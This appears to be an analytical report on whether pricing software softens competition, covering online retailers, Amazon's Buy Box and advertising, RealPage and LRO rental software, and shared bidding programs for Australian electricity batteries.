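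Retailers that updated their prices more often charged less. For identical products, the retailer with daily updates charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the two with weekly updates charged 28% and 33% more. The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after one weekly retailer changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and the second fastest did so 34% more often.

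Brown and MacKay show that a fast seller can raise everyone's prices even if it undercuts its rival instead of matching it. In their example, two sellers have no costs, and the number of units each sells equals 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If a rival charges *r*, a seller earns the most by charging (1 + *r*)/2. When both set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn 1.

Now suppose one seller can react immediately while the other must keep its price for a week.

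1. Whatever the slow seller charges, the fast seller will respond with its own most profitable price. If the slow seller charges *p*, the fast one charges (1 + *p*)/2.
2. The slow seller knows this. If it cuts its price, the fast seller will follow part of the way down, so the cut wins fewer customers than it would against a fixed price. If it raises its price, the fast seller will follow part of the way up.
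3. Taking the reaction into account, the slow seller's sales are 1.5 − 0.5*p*. It earns the most at a price of 1.50.
4. The fast seller then charges 1.25.

Both prices are above 1, and both sellers earn more, with 1.125 for the slow one and 1.5625 for the fast one. Neither has agreed to anything or threatened a price war. The slow seller has no reason to buy fast software too, because if that software simply set a new price each time, both prices would go back to 1.

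How much prices rise depends on how readily customers switch sellers. In the two-seller market from the start of this report, a price cut takes fewer customers from the rival, so by the same reasoning the slow seller's price rises by only about 4% and the fast seller's by about 1%.

If both sellers commit to rules that react to each other's prices, prices can go higher. Suppose that in Brown and MacKay's example each repricer charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both prices settle at 1.50, which maximises the sellers' joint profit in this market, and neither seller can gain by changing its rule. The rules look harmless and don't depend on past behaviour. But other pairs of rules would support almost any other price, so the model shows only that high prices are possible.

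To estimate the size of the effect, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five retailers and simulated what would happen if they all set prices at the same time. The differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and lowered consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, by 4.1%. The effect ranged from 1.7% at one of the weekly retailers to 10.1% at the second fastest. If it held for all personal care products these retailers sell online, customers would lose about $300 million a year.

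The simulation assumes that retailers follow the model, so it can't test whether they do. It also uses Google searches to approximate market shares and assumes that all five retailers have the same costs. When the simulation gives every retailer the same repricing speed, the two that actually reprice weekly still charge about 32% and 36% more than the one that reprices fastest, because their customers are less inclined to shop elsewhere. Differences between the retailers' customers therefore explain most of the observed price gap, so the gap, though striking, is weak evidence that speed has softened competition.

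### How the platform shapes the result

A marketplace determines how much a seller gains from a low price. If the cheapest offer always won Amazon's Buy Box, sellers would have a strong incentive to undercut each other, and then to reset their prices to escape the resulting price war. *Steering in One Click*, Raval's study of about 800,000 products in the US, the UK, Germany and France, reports that the winner is often not the cheapest offer.

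Introducing a Buy Box seems to help customers when sellers compete hard for it. *Algorithmic Assortment Curation* found that more sellers offered a product afterwards and that prices were lower where competition for the Buy Box was intense, although the marketplace as a whole became more concentrated.

Amazon can also withhold the Buy Box from every seller of a product, a practice called suppression in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026). In Germany, its policy has excluded offers with "significantly high prices". A rule like this could limit how much a resetter can raise its price. It also gives Amazon influence over what independent sellers charge, and Germany's competition authority objected in February 2026, according to *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency*, a Phoenix Center policy paper.

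Amazon is also a seller, and US regulators have challenged its own pricing program, Project Nessie. Amazon's presence as a seller can raise or lower prices. Eisfeld, Yan and Yu found that independent sellers' prices fell by 6% in the days after Amazon began to sell the same product and rose by 5% after it stopped. Li and Shakhgildyan (2026) studied brand gating, in which Amazon restricts who may sell a brand. Amazon then entered with newer and more expensive products, won the Buy Box in over 70% of cases, and kept prices high. A plausible explanation for the difference is that Amazon was an extra competitor in the first study but also controlled who could compete in the second.

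Platforms also sell advertising, which can reverse the usual prediction about learning programs. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates two sellers of competing products whose programs learn what price to charge and how much to bid for a sponsored position at the top of the search results. Some shoppers look only at the sponsored product, and the rest compare both.

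If all shoppers compare, the programs settle on a price of 1.70, against a competitive price of about 1.47 and a unit cost of 1. As more shoppers look only at the top, the sponsored position becomes more valuable. Sellers that compete bid more for it and pass the expense on to customers. The programs learn to bid less, which saves both sellers money. When enough shoppers look only at the top, this saving outweighs the higher margin, and prices fall below the competitive level.

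Customers benefit here only because advertising had made the competitive price so high. If the two sellers coordinated perfectly, they would stop bidding but still charge at least as much as competing sellers would in a market without advertising. The platform loses advertising revenue, and raising the minimum bid doesn't help much because the programs respond by bidding even less. The platform can recover some of the money by charging higher commissions on sales.

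Zhao and Berman checked the prediction against data on 2 million Amazon products from more than 2,000 search terms. Prices were lower where sellers used pricing software heavily and it took shoppers a lot of effort to look further down the page. This agrees with the simulation. But the data can't show that lower bids were the reason, because sellers' bids are private and Zhao and Berman inferred the use of software from how sellers' prices moved together.

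The effect should also differ between products. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, Berman says that advertising matters more for products like toothpaste and toilet paper, while people compare much more when they buy electronics. Learning programs would then be more likely to raise the price of a laptop than of toothpaste, though they could also raise toothpaste prices if buyer agents did the comparing.

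## Rental pricing software and apartment rents

Merchants on Amazon can choose from well over a hundred repricers, so two competitors may easily use different ones. Large American landlords had much less choice: until the end of 2017, almost every landlord with pricing software used either RealPage's YieldStar or the Rainmaker Group's Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage then bought LRO and had more than 95% of users as customers. Apartments therefore offer evidence on what happens when competitors rely on a shared provider.

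Owners of large buildings often hire a management company to run them, and that company usually chooses the pricing software. The software recommends a rent for each type of apartment and lease length. Managers can change or ignore the recommendation but reportedly accept it most of the time. Tenants, several states and the US Department of Justice have sued RealPage, a maker of this software, which settled with the department in November 2025.

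### How YieldStar and LRO recommended rents

RealPage has described YieldStar's method only in outline. The program uses a building's own rents and vacancies to determine whether a rent should rise, fall or stay the same. It then uses pooled, anonymised rent data from many properties to estimate how strongly renters respond to price, and sets the size of the change from that estimate. RealPage says a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. By that description, YieldStar is not a repricer, because it doesn't use a rule to set one landlord's rent from another's.

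Rainmaker developed LRO separately from YieldStar, and LRO relied less on rivals' data. According to the Justice Department's complaint, quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), YieldStar drew on private transaction records from competitors' management software, while LRO did not need the same type or quantity of records. The two programs still had separate databases in 2024, more than six years after RealPage bought LRO.

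The rent the program recommends depends on which response to price it estimates. If one building raises its rent, some of its renters move to the building across the street. If every user of the program raises rents together, fewer renters leave, because some of the alternatives have also become more expensive. A program that uses the response a single building faces will recommend the competitive price, while one that uses the response all its users face as a group will recommend the price that maximises their joint profit. The program could use the same pooled data for either calculation, and it is unclear from RealPage's public descriptions which one it made.

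### Which landlords used the software

Calder-Wang and Kim collected adoption dates for pricing software by hand from archived conference surveys, suppliers' press releases and managers' social media pages. They matched these to annual rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, covering 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments had it. All 20 of the largest management companies used it.

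The share of buildings using pricing software was 3% in Milwaukee and 44% in Raleigh-Durham, and in Irvine, California, 72 of 78 buildings had adopted it. Calder-Wang and Kim's count of 2.42 million apartments with the software in 2019 looks about right, since RealPage's own disclosures imply about 2.55 million.

Unlike the German fuel researchers, Calder-Wang and Kim knew which program each landlord had bought. Their adoption dates are less reliable for individual buildings, however, because the data list only the company that managed each building in 2019. Greystar, the largest manager, adopted the software in 2010, so a building it took over in 2017 would wrongly count as an adopter for the previous seven years. Calder-Wang and Kim expect such errors to make the software's effects look smaller than they were.

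The software is more common in expensive buildings, so a simple comparison of rents would be misleading. The typical building that uses it dates from 1995, compared with 1980 for the typical building that doesn't, and buildings that use it are about twice as likely to be in the top quality class. *Is Algorithmic Pricing Raising Your Rent?*, a student project at Berkeley, found that buildings with RealPage software charged $0.23 more per square foot each month than similar buildings without it. That is $207 a month for a 900-square-foot apartment, several times any estimate of what coordination costs renters, so much of the gap probably reflects remaining differences between the buildings.

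### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Responsive pricing and coordination can both raise rents, so Calder-Wang and Kim worked out where their effects should differ.

| Comparison | Responsive pricing in a slump | Responsive pricing in a boom | Coordination at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters against non-adopters in the same market | Lower rent, higher occupancy | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Same or higher rent, lower occupancy |
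| Adopters, as more landlords adopt | Rent and occupancy fall | Rent and occupancy rise | Rent rises, occupancy falls |

A slump is therefore the most useful time to compare adopters with non-adopters. In 2009, the worst year of the recession, adopters charged 3.8% less than non-adopters of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. They also cut rents more where unemployment rose faster. Coordination would not explain either result. From 2013, adopters charged more than non-adopters. In 2015, their rents were 2.7% higher and their occupancy was about 0.7 percentage points lower.

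The evidence for responsive pricing comes mainly from rents. Adopters' occupancy was 0.4 percentage points higher in 2009, but this difference could easily be due to chance. To check whether the results arose because better managers adopted sooner, Calder-Wang and Kim instrumented for adoption with the software's penetration in other metropolitan areas where a manager operated. This also gave lower rents in 2009, but the estimated cut of about 16% is hard to believe, and the occupancy estimate became negative.

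Slow reactions are also unlikely to explain the whole gap in the recovery. Landlords without software should have caught up after a few years of steady growth, but they still charged about 2% less in 2018. Many managers follow the rule of thumb "keep the building full", which can keep rents below the most profitable level even without competition. Software that corrected this habit would raise rents permanently. Coordination could do the same, and comparing adopters with non-adopters in a boom cannot separate the two effects.

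### Neighbourhoods where many landlords share a program

Calder-Wang and Kim next compared adopters in neighbourhoods with different levels of software adoption. Suppose demand rises and landlords without software are slow to raise rents, so their cheap apartments fill up. Without coordination, fewer cheap apartments remain as more landlords adopt the software, and adopters can have both higher rents and fuller buildings. With coordination, more adoption leaves fewer outside competitors, so the group can charge more and accept some extra vacancies.

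*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* found higher rents and lower occupancy, the pattern that coordination predicts. When a program's share of a census tract, a small neighbourhood, rose by 20 percentage points, its users' rents rose by about 0.8% for YieldStar and 1.4% for LRO, and their occupancy fell by 0.8 and 1.1 points. On a rent of $1,800, these increases are about $15 and $26 a month. The estimates compare each building with itself over time and remove changes common to similar buildings in the same metropolitan area. An earlier draft reported this pattern during periods of recovery in markets where the software was widely used. In the 2026 version, the pattern for adopters holds in nearly all years.

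Stronger demand can't easily explain this result, because it would raise occupancy, but rising costs could. If property taxes, for example, went up fastest in neighbourhoods where the big managers were expanding, rents would rise and occupancy would fall there without any coordination.

The result is also less robust for YieldStar than for LRO. YieldStar's effect on rent was not statistically significant when the analysis used postcode areas instead of census tracts, or when comparisons were limited to smaller parts of each metropolitan area. LRO's effect was significant in both cases. Neither program's share of a census tract had a clear effect on buildings using the other program. Oddly, in the larger postcode areas, a higher LRO share was associated with lower occupancy at YieldStar buildings, while a higher YieldStar share was associated with higher occupancy at LRO buildings.

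### Testing whether landlords priced as a group

To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim ran a conduct test on ten cities, including Seattle, Atlanta and Los Angeles. They estimated how renters choose between apartments, using rents, occupancy and census data on household income, size and age. By their estimates, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% loses 3.26% of its renters (an elasticity of −3.26). If all the buildings in the data raised rents by 1%, they would lose 1.30% of their renters overall. About 79% of renters who leave a building move to housing outside the data, such as small buildings and rented houses.

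Each landlord then sets rents to maximise

own profit + *τ* × (profits of other landlords using the same program).

Here *τ* is the conduct parameter, which ranges from 0 (own-profit pricing) to 1 (joint-profit pricing). The sum excludes landlords who use the other program or no program.

A simplified version, in which all buildings are alike, shows what difference *τ* makes. Let *e* be the size of a single building's elasticity and *D* the share of its departing renters who go to other landlords with the same program. The most profitable margin, as a share of rent, is then

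1 / (*e* × (1 − *τD*)).

With *e* = 3.26 and *τ* = 0, the margin is 30.7% of rent. In the data, 21% of departing renters move to another building in the data. If a fifth of these buildings use the same program, about 4% of departing renters would go to a landlord with that program, and the margin at *τ* = 1 would be 32.0%. Coordination raises the margin only slightly because most departing renters don't go to a landlord with the same program.

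The test uses changes in competition that should affect margins but not costs. Suppose a similar building opens next door and uses the same program. The older building's margin should fall, but by less if the landlords maximise joint profit than if each maximises its own. If the rent hardly falls, the own-profit model can explain this only if the older building's costs rose just as the new one opened, whereas the joint-profit model can explain it without a rise in costs.

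Calder-Wang and Kim look for these coincidences across all the buildings:

1. For each model of conduct, they calculate the margin it predicts and subtract it from the rent, which gives the cost the model implies.
2. They remove the part of the cost that goes with the particular building or with how full it is.
3. They check whether the remaining cost varies with how many close substitutes the building has. The better model is the one with less of this unexplained link.

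For 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit model fits better for users of each program. The test statistic for full coordination is 2.21 for LRO and 2.82 for YieldStar in the results table (2.67 and 2.93 in the text), and values above 1.96 are statistically significant. Both remain significant when the test treats all buildings under one management company as a single firm. This check is useful because a manager could coordinate its own buildings without software.

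The test found no significant coordination between users of different programs. The test statistic was 0.46 for no coordination across programs against full coordination, and 1.92, just short of significance, with a conduct parameter of 0.1. Weak coordination across programs therefore remains possible.

The test can only compare the models it is given, so joint-profit pricing can fit better than own-profit pricing even if neither is quite right. The test also gives little information about how strongly landlords weigh each other's profits, because every weight from 0.1 to 1 fits significantly better than 0 for both programs.

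Both models also imply that letting an apartment costs the landlord a surprising amount. If the typical margin is 31% of rent, letting an $1,800 apartment costs about $1,250 a month, yet most of the expense of owning a building is the same whether or not one apartment is occupied. Part of the implied cost may be the lost chance of a better-paying tenant later, and part may be error in the demand estimates.

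### How much renters pay for coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that pricing to maximize joint profit rather than own profit added an average of $24.90 a month to the margin on each apartment using pricing software in 2019, about 1.4% of rent. RealPage's disclosures imply that its software covered 4.2 million apartments nationwide in 2023. Multiplying the two figures gives $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. The paper puts the total at $1.5 billion a year, which does not follow from its own figures.

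The $25 is a difference between two models, not an observed rent increase. It assumes full coordination within each program and applies an average from ten cities in 2019 to the whole country. It also leaves out landlords without software, who would probably raise their rents when competitors did. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Calder-Wang and Kim instead gave $53 a month as the headline figure. In the paper, that figure assumes that all YieldStar and LRO users coordinated with each other after the merger. It would mean $2.7 billion a year, but the test for 2018 and 2019 does not significantly favour full coordination in that larger group.

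The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that coordination cost renters in buildings with the software $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The Council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's research, so its estimate does not independently confirm their findings.

The CEA's appendix uses two elasticities from a 2024 draft of that research, −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartments together. Suppose a pricing program covers 20% of a city's apartments and the rent is $1,800.

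1. The elasticity for the program's users as a group lies a fifth of the way from −4.79 to −1.93, at −4.22.
2. If these users maximise joint profit, their margin is $1,800 / 4.22, or $427. The cost is therefore $1,373.
3. A landlord with that cost who priced independently would charge $1,373 / (1 − 1/4.79), or $1,736.
4. Coordination therefore costs the renter $64 a month.

Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 elasticities are considerably smaller, and putting them into the same steps makes the estimate larger.

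| Elasticities from | Single building | All apartments | Users as a group | Implied cost | Independent rent | Cost of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft | −4.79 | −1.93 | −4.22 | $1,373 | $1,736 | $64 |
| 2026 version | −3.26 | −1.30 | −2.87 | $1,172 | $1,691 | $109 |

The larger figure of $109 is hard to reconcile with the $25 in the 2026 paper. Most of the gap seems to come from the elasticity for all apartments. If all the buildings in the data raised rents together, each would keep the 21% of departing renters who would otherwise have moved to another of these buildings, but would still lose the other 79%. The elasticity should therefore be about 0.79 × 3.26, or 2.6, rather than 1.30. With 2.6, the CEA's method gives $35 a month at the same penetration. This calculation treats all buildings as alike, but it suggests that the 2026 estimates support a cost much closer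 to $25 than to $70.

### Why the 2017 merger matters

RealPage's purchase of LRO should have been a good natural experiment. If each program coordinated its own users, combining the programs would create a larger coordinated group, with the biggest effect where both had many customers. Calder-Wang and Kim measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up squared market shares. Seattle's apartment owners score 61, far below the 1,800 at which the Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated. The score is 2,796 when all the users of a program are counted as one firm.

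The study found no significant effect of the merger on rents or occupancy in the following year. If each program had 20% of the apartments in an area, the merger would raise the index by 800 points, and the study's estimate implies that rents would change by between −0.45% and +0.17%. In the study's model, full coordination between the two groups would have added about $28 a month to adopters' rents. With 40% of apartments adopting, that would raise the average rent by about 0.6%. This increase is above the estimated range, so rapid, full coordination across the programs is unlikely.

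The merger doesn't show whether users of the same program were already coordinating. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that RealPage had not yet combined the two systems, YieldStar and LRO, and there is good evidence for this. LRO covered about 1.5 million apartments both at the time of the merger and in 2023, so its users had not moved to YieldStar in large numbers. The Berkeley project also found no consistent effect of the merger. But a real test would require a date on which RealPage merged the systems' calculations or data.

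### Why LRO's result is awkward

The conduct test favours coordination among LRO users as well as YieldStar users, and the link between penetration and rents is steadier for LRO. If landlords needed private data from rivals to coordinate, the effect should be stronger for YieldStar. Either pooled private data were not essential, or the tests are picking up something else that both groups of landlords share.

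A shared program could raise rents without such data if it ignored competitors when estimating how customers respond to price, as the software in Baek, Farias and Wu's simulations does. This error would get worse as the program spread, because more rents would move together. Calder-Wang and Kim list it among several possible mechanisms, along with correlated price experiments, learning algorithms and a program designed to maximise joint profit.

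Pooled information could also raise rents without coordination. If two landlords each get a few more inquiries than usual, neither can tell from its own records whether demand has risen or it was just a good week. Software that combines both buildings' records can detect a real rise in demand and recommend that both charge more. Their rents then rise together, although each landlord still cares only about its own profit. The conduct test doesn't account for this possibility because both of its models assume that landlords already know the demand they face.

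*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating the two effects. It works out which costs could make the observed rents consistent with own-profit pricing under any pattern of information, without assuming what each landlord knew. If the only costs that work are implausible, better information cannot explain the rents, and landlords must have sustained them by punishing undercutting. The January 2026 draft is preliminary, and it uses demand estimates from 2024 that Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised heavily.

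### Whether full buildings limit the gain

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating because their buildings are nearly full. A landlord who raises the rent usually worries about losing renters to the building next door, but a building with no vacancies can't take them, so it is hardly a competitor. Average US occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, and they conclude that the gain from coordinating is tiny at such levels. Two of the four authors have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

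*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) provides the underlying model, in which renters arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and leave. Letting an apartment now means giving up the chance of a better-paying tenant later. The model compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, those who know everyone's, and those who maximise joint profit. The gain from joint-profit pricing shrinks as occupancy rises.

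In this model, sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder. A landlord cuts its rent when it knows that its rivals have empty apartments and raises it when it knows that they are full. Rivals respond in the same way, and average rents are lower than if every landlord had set one rent for average conditions. Similarly, Byrne and colleagues found that competition between fuel retailers weakened after one lost access to shared price data.

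The capacity argument could explain why the effect on rents is only about 1.4%, but Doane and colleagues overstate how unusual such a small effect is. They compare an estimate of 1.5% of rent with a 28% rise in margins at German fuel stations, but the German effect was also only about 2% of the pump price. Measured on margins, the apartment effect is about 4.5%, which is still smaller than the German one, though this difference depends on the doubtful cost estimates above.

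Landlords also partly choose their occupancy. A group that coordinates would accept more vacancies, as adopters did where use of the software rose, so high average occupancy doesn't prevent coordination. The argument does point to a weakness in the conduct test, though. Calder-Wang and Kim allow the cost of letting to rise as a building fills, but renters in their model can still move to full buildings. This would overstate how much landlords compete, and therefore how much they gain by coordinating.

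### Whether landlords adopted the software together

Firms that use the same pricing program may maximise joint profit without having agreed to do so. Harrington proposes a test that links prices to how firms decided to adopt the program. In his model, the provider can respond to changes in demand that its customers can't track on their own, and it designs the program to earn the highest possible fee.

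If landlords adopt the software only as a group, the provider maximises their joint profit, as a cartel would. If each landlord decides independently, one who refuses the software can undercut everyone who uses it. Higher prices then make refusing more attractive and reduce the fee the provider can charge. The provider therefore keeps the average price at the competitive level and earns its fee by setting prices that respond better to demand.

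The average prices below give a sense of the size of the effect. They come from Harrington's formulas, using the demand figures from the two-seller market at the start of this report but assuming many sellers.

| Share of sellers adopting | Adopters, if they adopt as a group | Non-adopters, if others adopt as a group | Everyone, if adoption is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
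| 50% | 1.76 | 1.58 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 2.08 | – | 1.56 |

Harrington prefers to test whether adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that adopt. Rents followed this pattern for users of both YieldStar and LRO. He proposes treating such a result as a "plus factor", meaning circumstantial evidence that can support a finding of agreement when combined with other evidence. He also warns that the test can be biased if firms with different costs adopt at different times. Calder-Wang and Kim raise a similar concern about neighbourhoods where costs were rising.

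Finding that rents rise with the software's penetration is weaker evidence of an agreement among landlords than the model suggests. Landlords in the model understand how the program sets prices and can compare their profits with and without it, whereas real managers may see only that their income rose after they signed up. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a provider could keep its customers by recommending coordinated rents, since each customer would benefit more as more landlords joined. RealPage's customer renewal rate was about 96.5% in 2019. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington himself accepts that a provider may have reason to recommend supracompetitive prices without its customers' support or knowledge. If a provider did this, rents would rise with penetration even if every landlord had adopted the software independently.

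Rent and occupancy data alone can't distinguish these cases. An authority that can demand the program's code could check whether the program used the response of one building's renters or the combined response of all its users' renters.

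## Electricity batteries that share a bidding program

The operator of Australia's National Electricity Market publishes every bid and calculates prices by known rules, so a researcher can change one bid, rerun the calculation and see what each seller would have earned. Calder-Wang and Kim had to estimate how renters choose apartments before they could test landlords' conduct, but no such estimate is needed here. Eschenbaum (2026) reran the calculation with changed bids for large batteries, using data from April 2025 to February 2026. In the evening, batteries on the two most common bidding programs passed up sales that would have made money for their owners but reduced the earnings of rival owners using the same program.

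### How a battery sells electricity

A battery buys electricity when it is cheap, usually around midday when solar output is high, and sells it in the evening. It can sell each unit only once, so selling at 6 p.m. means giving up what that unit would have earned at 7:30. Eschenbaum estimates that selling one more megawatt-hour (MWh) in the evening typically costs a half-full battery about A$132, mostly in lost later sales. For a nearly full battery in the middle of the day, the cost can be as low as A$1.

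The market holds an auction every five minutes in each region. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand, and every accepted seller receives the price of the last offer needed, called the clearing price. Each battery has a bid stack, a list of up to ten prices with the amount for sale at each. The owner must fix the ten prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, but can move capacity between them until the auction. Electricity offered above the clearing price goes unsold, so the owner can hold back electricity by moving capacity to a higher price.

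The energy writer Declan Kelly says in RenewEconomy's *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms* that every large battery in the market uses some form of bidding software, and that one without it would need a big team of traders to keep up. Eschenbaum linked 42 of the 52 batteries in the data to 11 providers. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of them and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10, and together these 24 made up about two-thirds of the capacity with a known provider. Tesla was the largest provider in Queensland and Victoria, with nearly 60% of that capacity in each, and Fluence had 63% in New South Wales. Mosaic's batteries in Eschenbaum's data total about 2.2 gigawatts, a small part of its business. Its worldwide total is more than 17.8 gigawatts of renewables and storage, according to Cate's (2025) industry workshop slides, *ESR Bidding and Market Design*.

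### Testing whether rivals' profits count

An owner may hold back electricity to raise the price it receives for the rest. Doing so is legal in this market as long as there is no collusion, according to another article in RenewEconomy. High bids alone therefore don't show that a program takes other owners' profits into account. Eschenbaum's test looks for restraint that doesn't pay for the owner:

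1. Estimate what the energy stored in each battery is worth if the battery keeps it for later.
2. Find a battery that offered capacity just above the clearing price, and move part of that capacity down to a price at which it would sell. Leave all other bids unchanged.
3. Clear the market again with an open-source copy of the operator's calculation. When Eschenbaum ran the copy on the original bids, it typically came within 5 cents per MWh of the actual price.
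4. Calculate how much the owner would have gained across all its batteries in the region, after subtracting the value of the energy used. Then calculate how much other owners on the same program would have lost.
5. Find the weight on those other owners' profits that best accounts for the gains the battery passed up. This weight is the conduct parameter.

Suppose the clearing price is A$150 per MWh, and a battery's owner is selling 60 megawatts and holding back another 60 that it values at A$120 per MWh. In five minutes, 60 megawatts delivers 5 MWh. Selling the extra 5 MWh would lower the price to A$147. The owner would make A$135 on the extra sales and lose A$15 on the existing ones, for a net gain of A$120. An owner interested only in its own profit would therefore sell the extra energy.

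Now suppose other owners' batteries on the same program are selling 600 megawatts. The lower price would cost them A$150. Holding back makes sense if the program puts a weight of at least 120/150, or 0.8, on their profits. If they were selling only 120 megawatts, they would lose A$30, and even a weight of 1 wouldn't justify passing up the A$120 gain. The test should therefore find more holding back where a provider controls a larger share of the batteries.

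### What the test found

Only 12 Tesla batteries and 7 Fluence batteries had a suitable rival-owned battery on the same program in their region. Eschenbaum tested them between 4 and 10 p.m., when prices are highest and batteries most often set them. Where the provider ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity on offer near the clearing price, the conduct parameter was above 0.75 and mostly 1 for both programs. Below 30%, counting other owners' profits hardly improved the fit. Above 70%, too few cases had more than one owner to draw a conclusion.

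A conduct parameter near 1 is weaker evidence of full joint-profit pricing than it appears. Selling more lowers the price, which nearly always hurts the other batteries on the program, so giving their losses more weight makes almost any restraint look reasonable. Eschenbaum's conduct test did not include changes in which a battery holds back even more, which could have shown that a weight of 1 was too high. Because the estimate can reach 1 even when the data barely favour it, Eschenbaum also looks at how much the fit improves. Even at best, counting other owners' profits removed less than about a third of the unexplained gains that the batteries passed up, measured by their squared size.

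The comparison with placebo groups is better evidence. Any battery selling near the clearing price loses money when that price falls, whatever software it uses. Eschenbaum therefore replaced the other batteries on the same program with groups that used different programs and had different owners, matched for number and capacity. If the test were detecting only a general incentive to avoid low prices, these groups should have explained the restraint equally well, but none of 500 did for either provider.

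This result also helps with a problem that Kelly raises. Some battery owners are electricity retailers that also own power stations, and those stations earn more when the price is high. Such a retailer might hold back its battery to benefit its own gas plant, a motive the test leaves out because it counts only batteries. But a placebo group that loses as much from a lower price should account for that motive just as well as the actual group does.

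An error shared by one program's clients is harder to rule out. If Autobidder overestimated later prices on some evenings, all its batteries would hold back too much at the same time. Each battery's profits might then correlate with the others' missed gains, which would not happen among batteries using different programs. Eschenbaum checked whether the missed sales looked profitable only in hindsight, once the price was known. The pattern was strongest in bids changed within 15 minutes of the auction, when forecasts should be good. This counts against hindsight as the explanation, but not against a lasting error in how the program values stored energy.

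Unseen costs are another possibility, because discharging wears out a battery and can conflict with its warranty or supply contracts. These costs would have to be between A$8 and A$59 per MWh to explain the results, and for Tesla in two ranges of market share, no finite cost would be enough. Eschenbaum compares these figures with a benchmark of A$11, which is how much the estimated value of stored energy moved when Eschenbaum varied the numerical settings. That benchmark doesn't measure what warranties or contracts cost, so unseen costs could still explain some of the results, particularly some of Fluence's.

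### What the 30% threshold means

The 30% is a provider's share of battery capacity close to the clearing price, excluding gas, hydro and other plants that compete with batteries. It corresponds to roughly 20% of the batteries installed in a region. A competition authority that looked only at ownership would miss concentration among providers. In Queensland and Victoria, which supply about three-quarters of the informative cases, this concentration was more than twice as high as concentration among owners.

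Eschenbaum describes 30% as a real threshold because there were enough cases below it to detect an improvement in fit as large as the one above it. But a program that always maximised joint profit would produce a smaller improvement at low shares, as in the example where the other owners stood to lose only A$30. The sudden rise at 30% is some evidence that behaviour changes there, but it could also be the point at which the effect becomes large enough to detect. Limiting providers to a 30% share would prevent the behaviour if the first explanation is right, but would mostly hide it if the second is.

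### A small cost, so far

The restraint cost consumers about A$5.5 million a year, of which A$3.1 million came from Tesla's program and A$2.4 million from Fluence's. For comparison, Kelly puts the 2024 revenue of an average 100-megawatt battery at A$15 million. The most profitable change to one battery's bid typically moved the regional price by only A$1.28 per MWh, but by more than A$6 in a tenth of cases.

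Eschenbaum considers the A$5.5 million estimate conservative because it changes one battery's bid at a time and holds the others fixed. If coordinating batteries stopped coordinating, they would all bid differently, and prices would fall further. But the estimate may also be too high. Electricity that a battery holds back at 6 p.m. can be sold at 8 p.m., which lowers the later price, and the estimate counts only the higher price at 6. Other sellers might also raise their own bids if the battery sold more at 6 p.m.

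The amount could grow quickly, since batteries made up 46% of the 64 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the grid in December 2025. Growth could also bring in more providers. Kelly stresses that bidding software lets small owners compete with the large generators that have long dominated the market. This benefit could easily be worth more than A$5.5 million a year.

### Who decides the bids

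Eschenbaum inferred which bidding program each battery used, based on company filings, public statements and hardware. For half of the 14 Tesla batteries, the evidence is indirect, typically that the owner bought Tesla equipment, which Tesla usually supplies with its own software. Wrong labels would probably weaken the pattern, but they would also make it harder to say what the batteries in each group have in common.

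Nobody outside the companies has published the programs' code, so it is unclear how either program could come to favour other clients. Kelly, whose RenewEconomy article predates the study, doubts that this market could support tacit collusion. Kelly argues that owners set their own limits and strategies and want different things from their batteries, and that an owner who did not hold back when others did could profit from the high prices. Kelly also thinks software companies would take a legal risk for little benefit to their clients.

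Eschenbaum replies to the first of these points that bids are too complex and change too often for owners to override them easily. That is probably right for a single five-minute auction, but an owner can still shape thousands of bids through the settings it chooses at the start. Harrington thinks a software company may have its own reasons to recommend high prices, and Kelly disagrees. We can't tell from the bids which of these accounts is correct. Eschenbaum says this is also the first evidence on shared bidding programs of this kind, so there are no estimates by other authors or for other markets to compare it with.

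### How common information moves prices together

On 1 July 2025, the market operator began publishing more data on the energy stored in batteries, including each region's total. Eschenbaum measured the correlation between pairs of batteries' bids during the day, before and after this reform. A correlation of 1 means the bids moved in step, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Pair of batteries | Price level of offers, before | After | Timing of bid changes, before | After |
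|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same program, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same program, different region | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different programs, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |

Batteries that share a bidding program and a region changed their bids at more similar times after the reform. The correlation between their price levels stayed about the same, so they stand out on this measure only because the correlation fell for other pairs. The period before the reform lasted just three months, from April to June, so some of the change may be seasonal.

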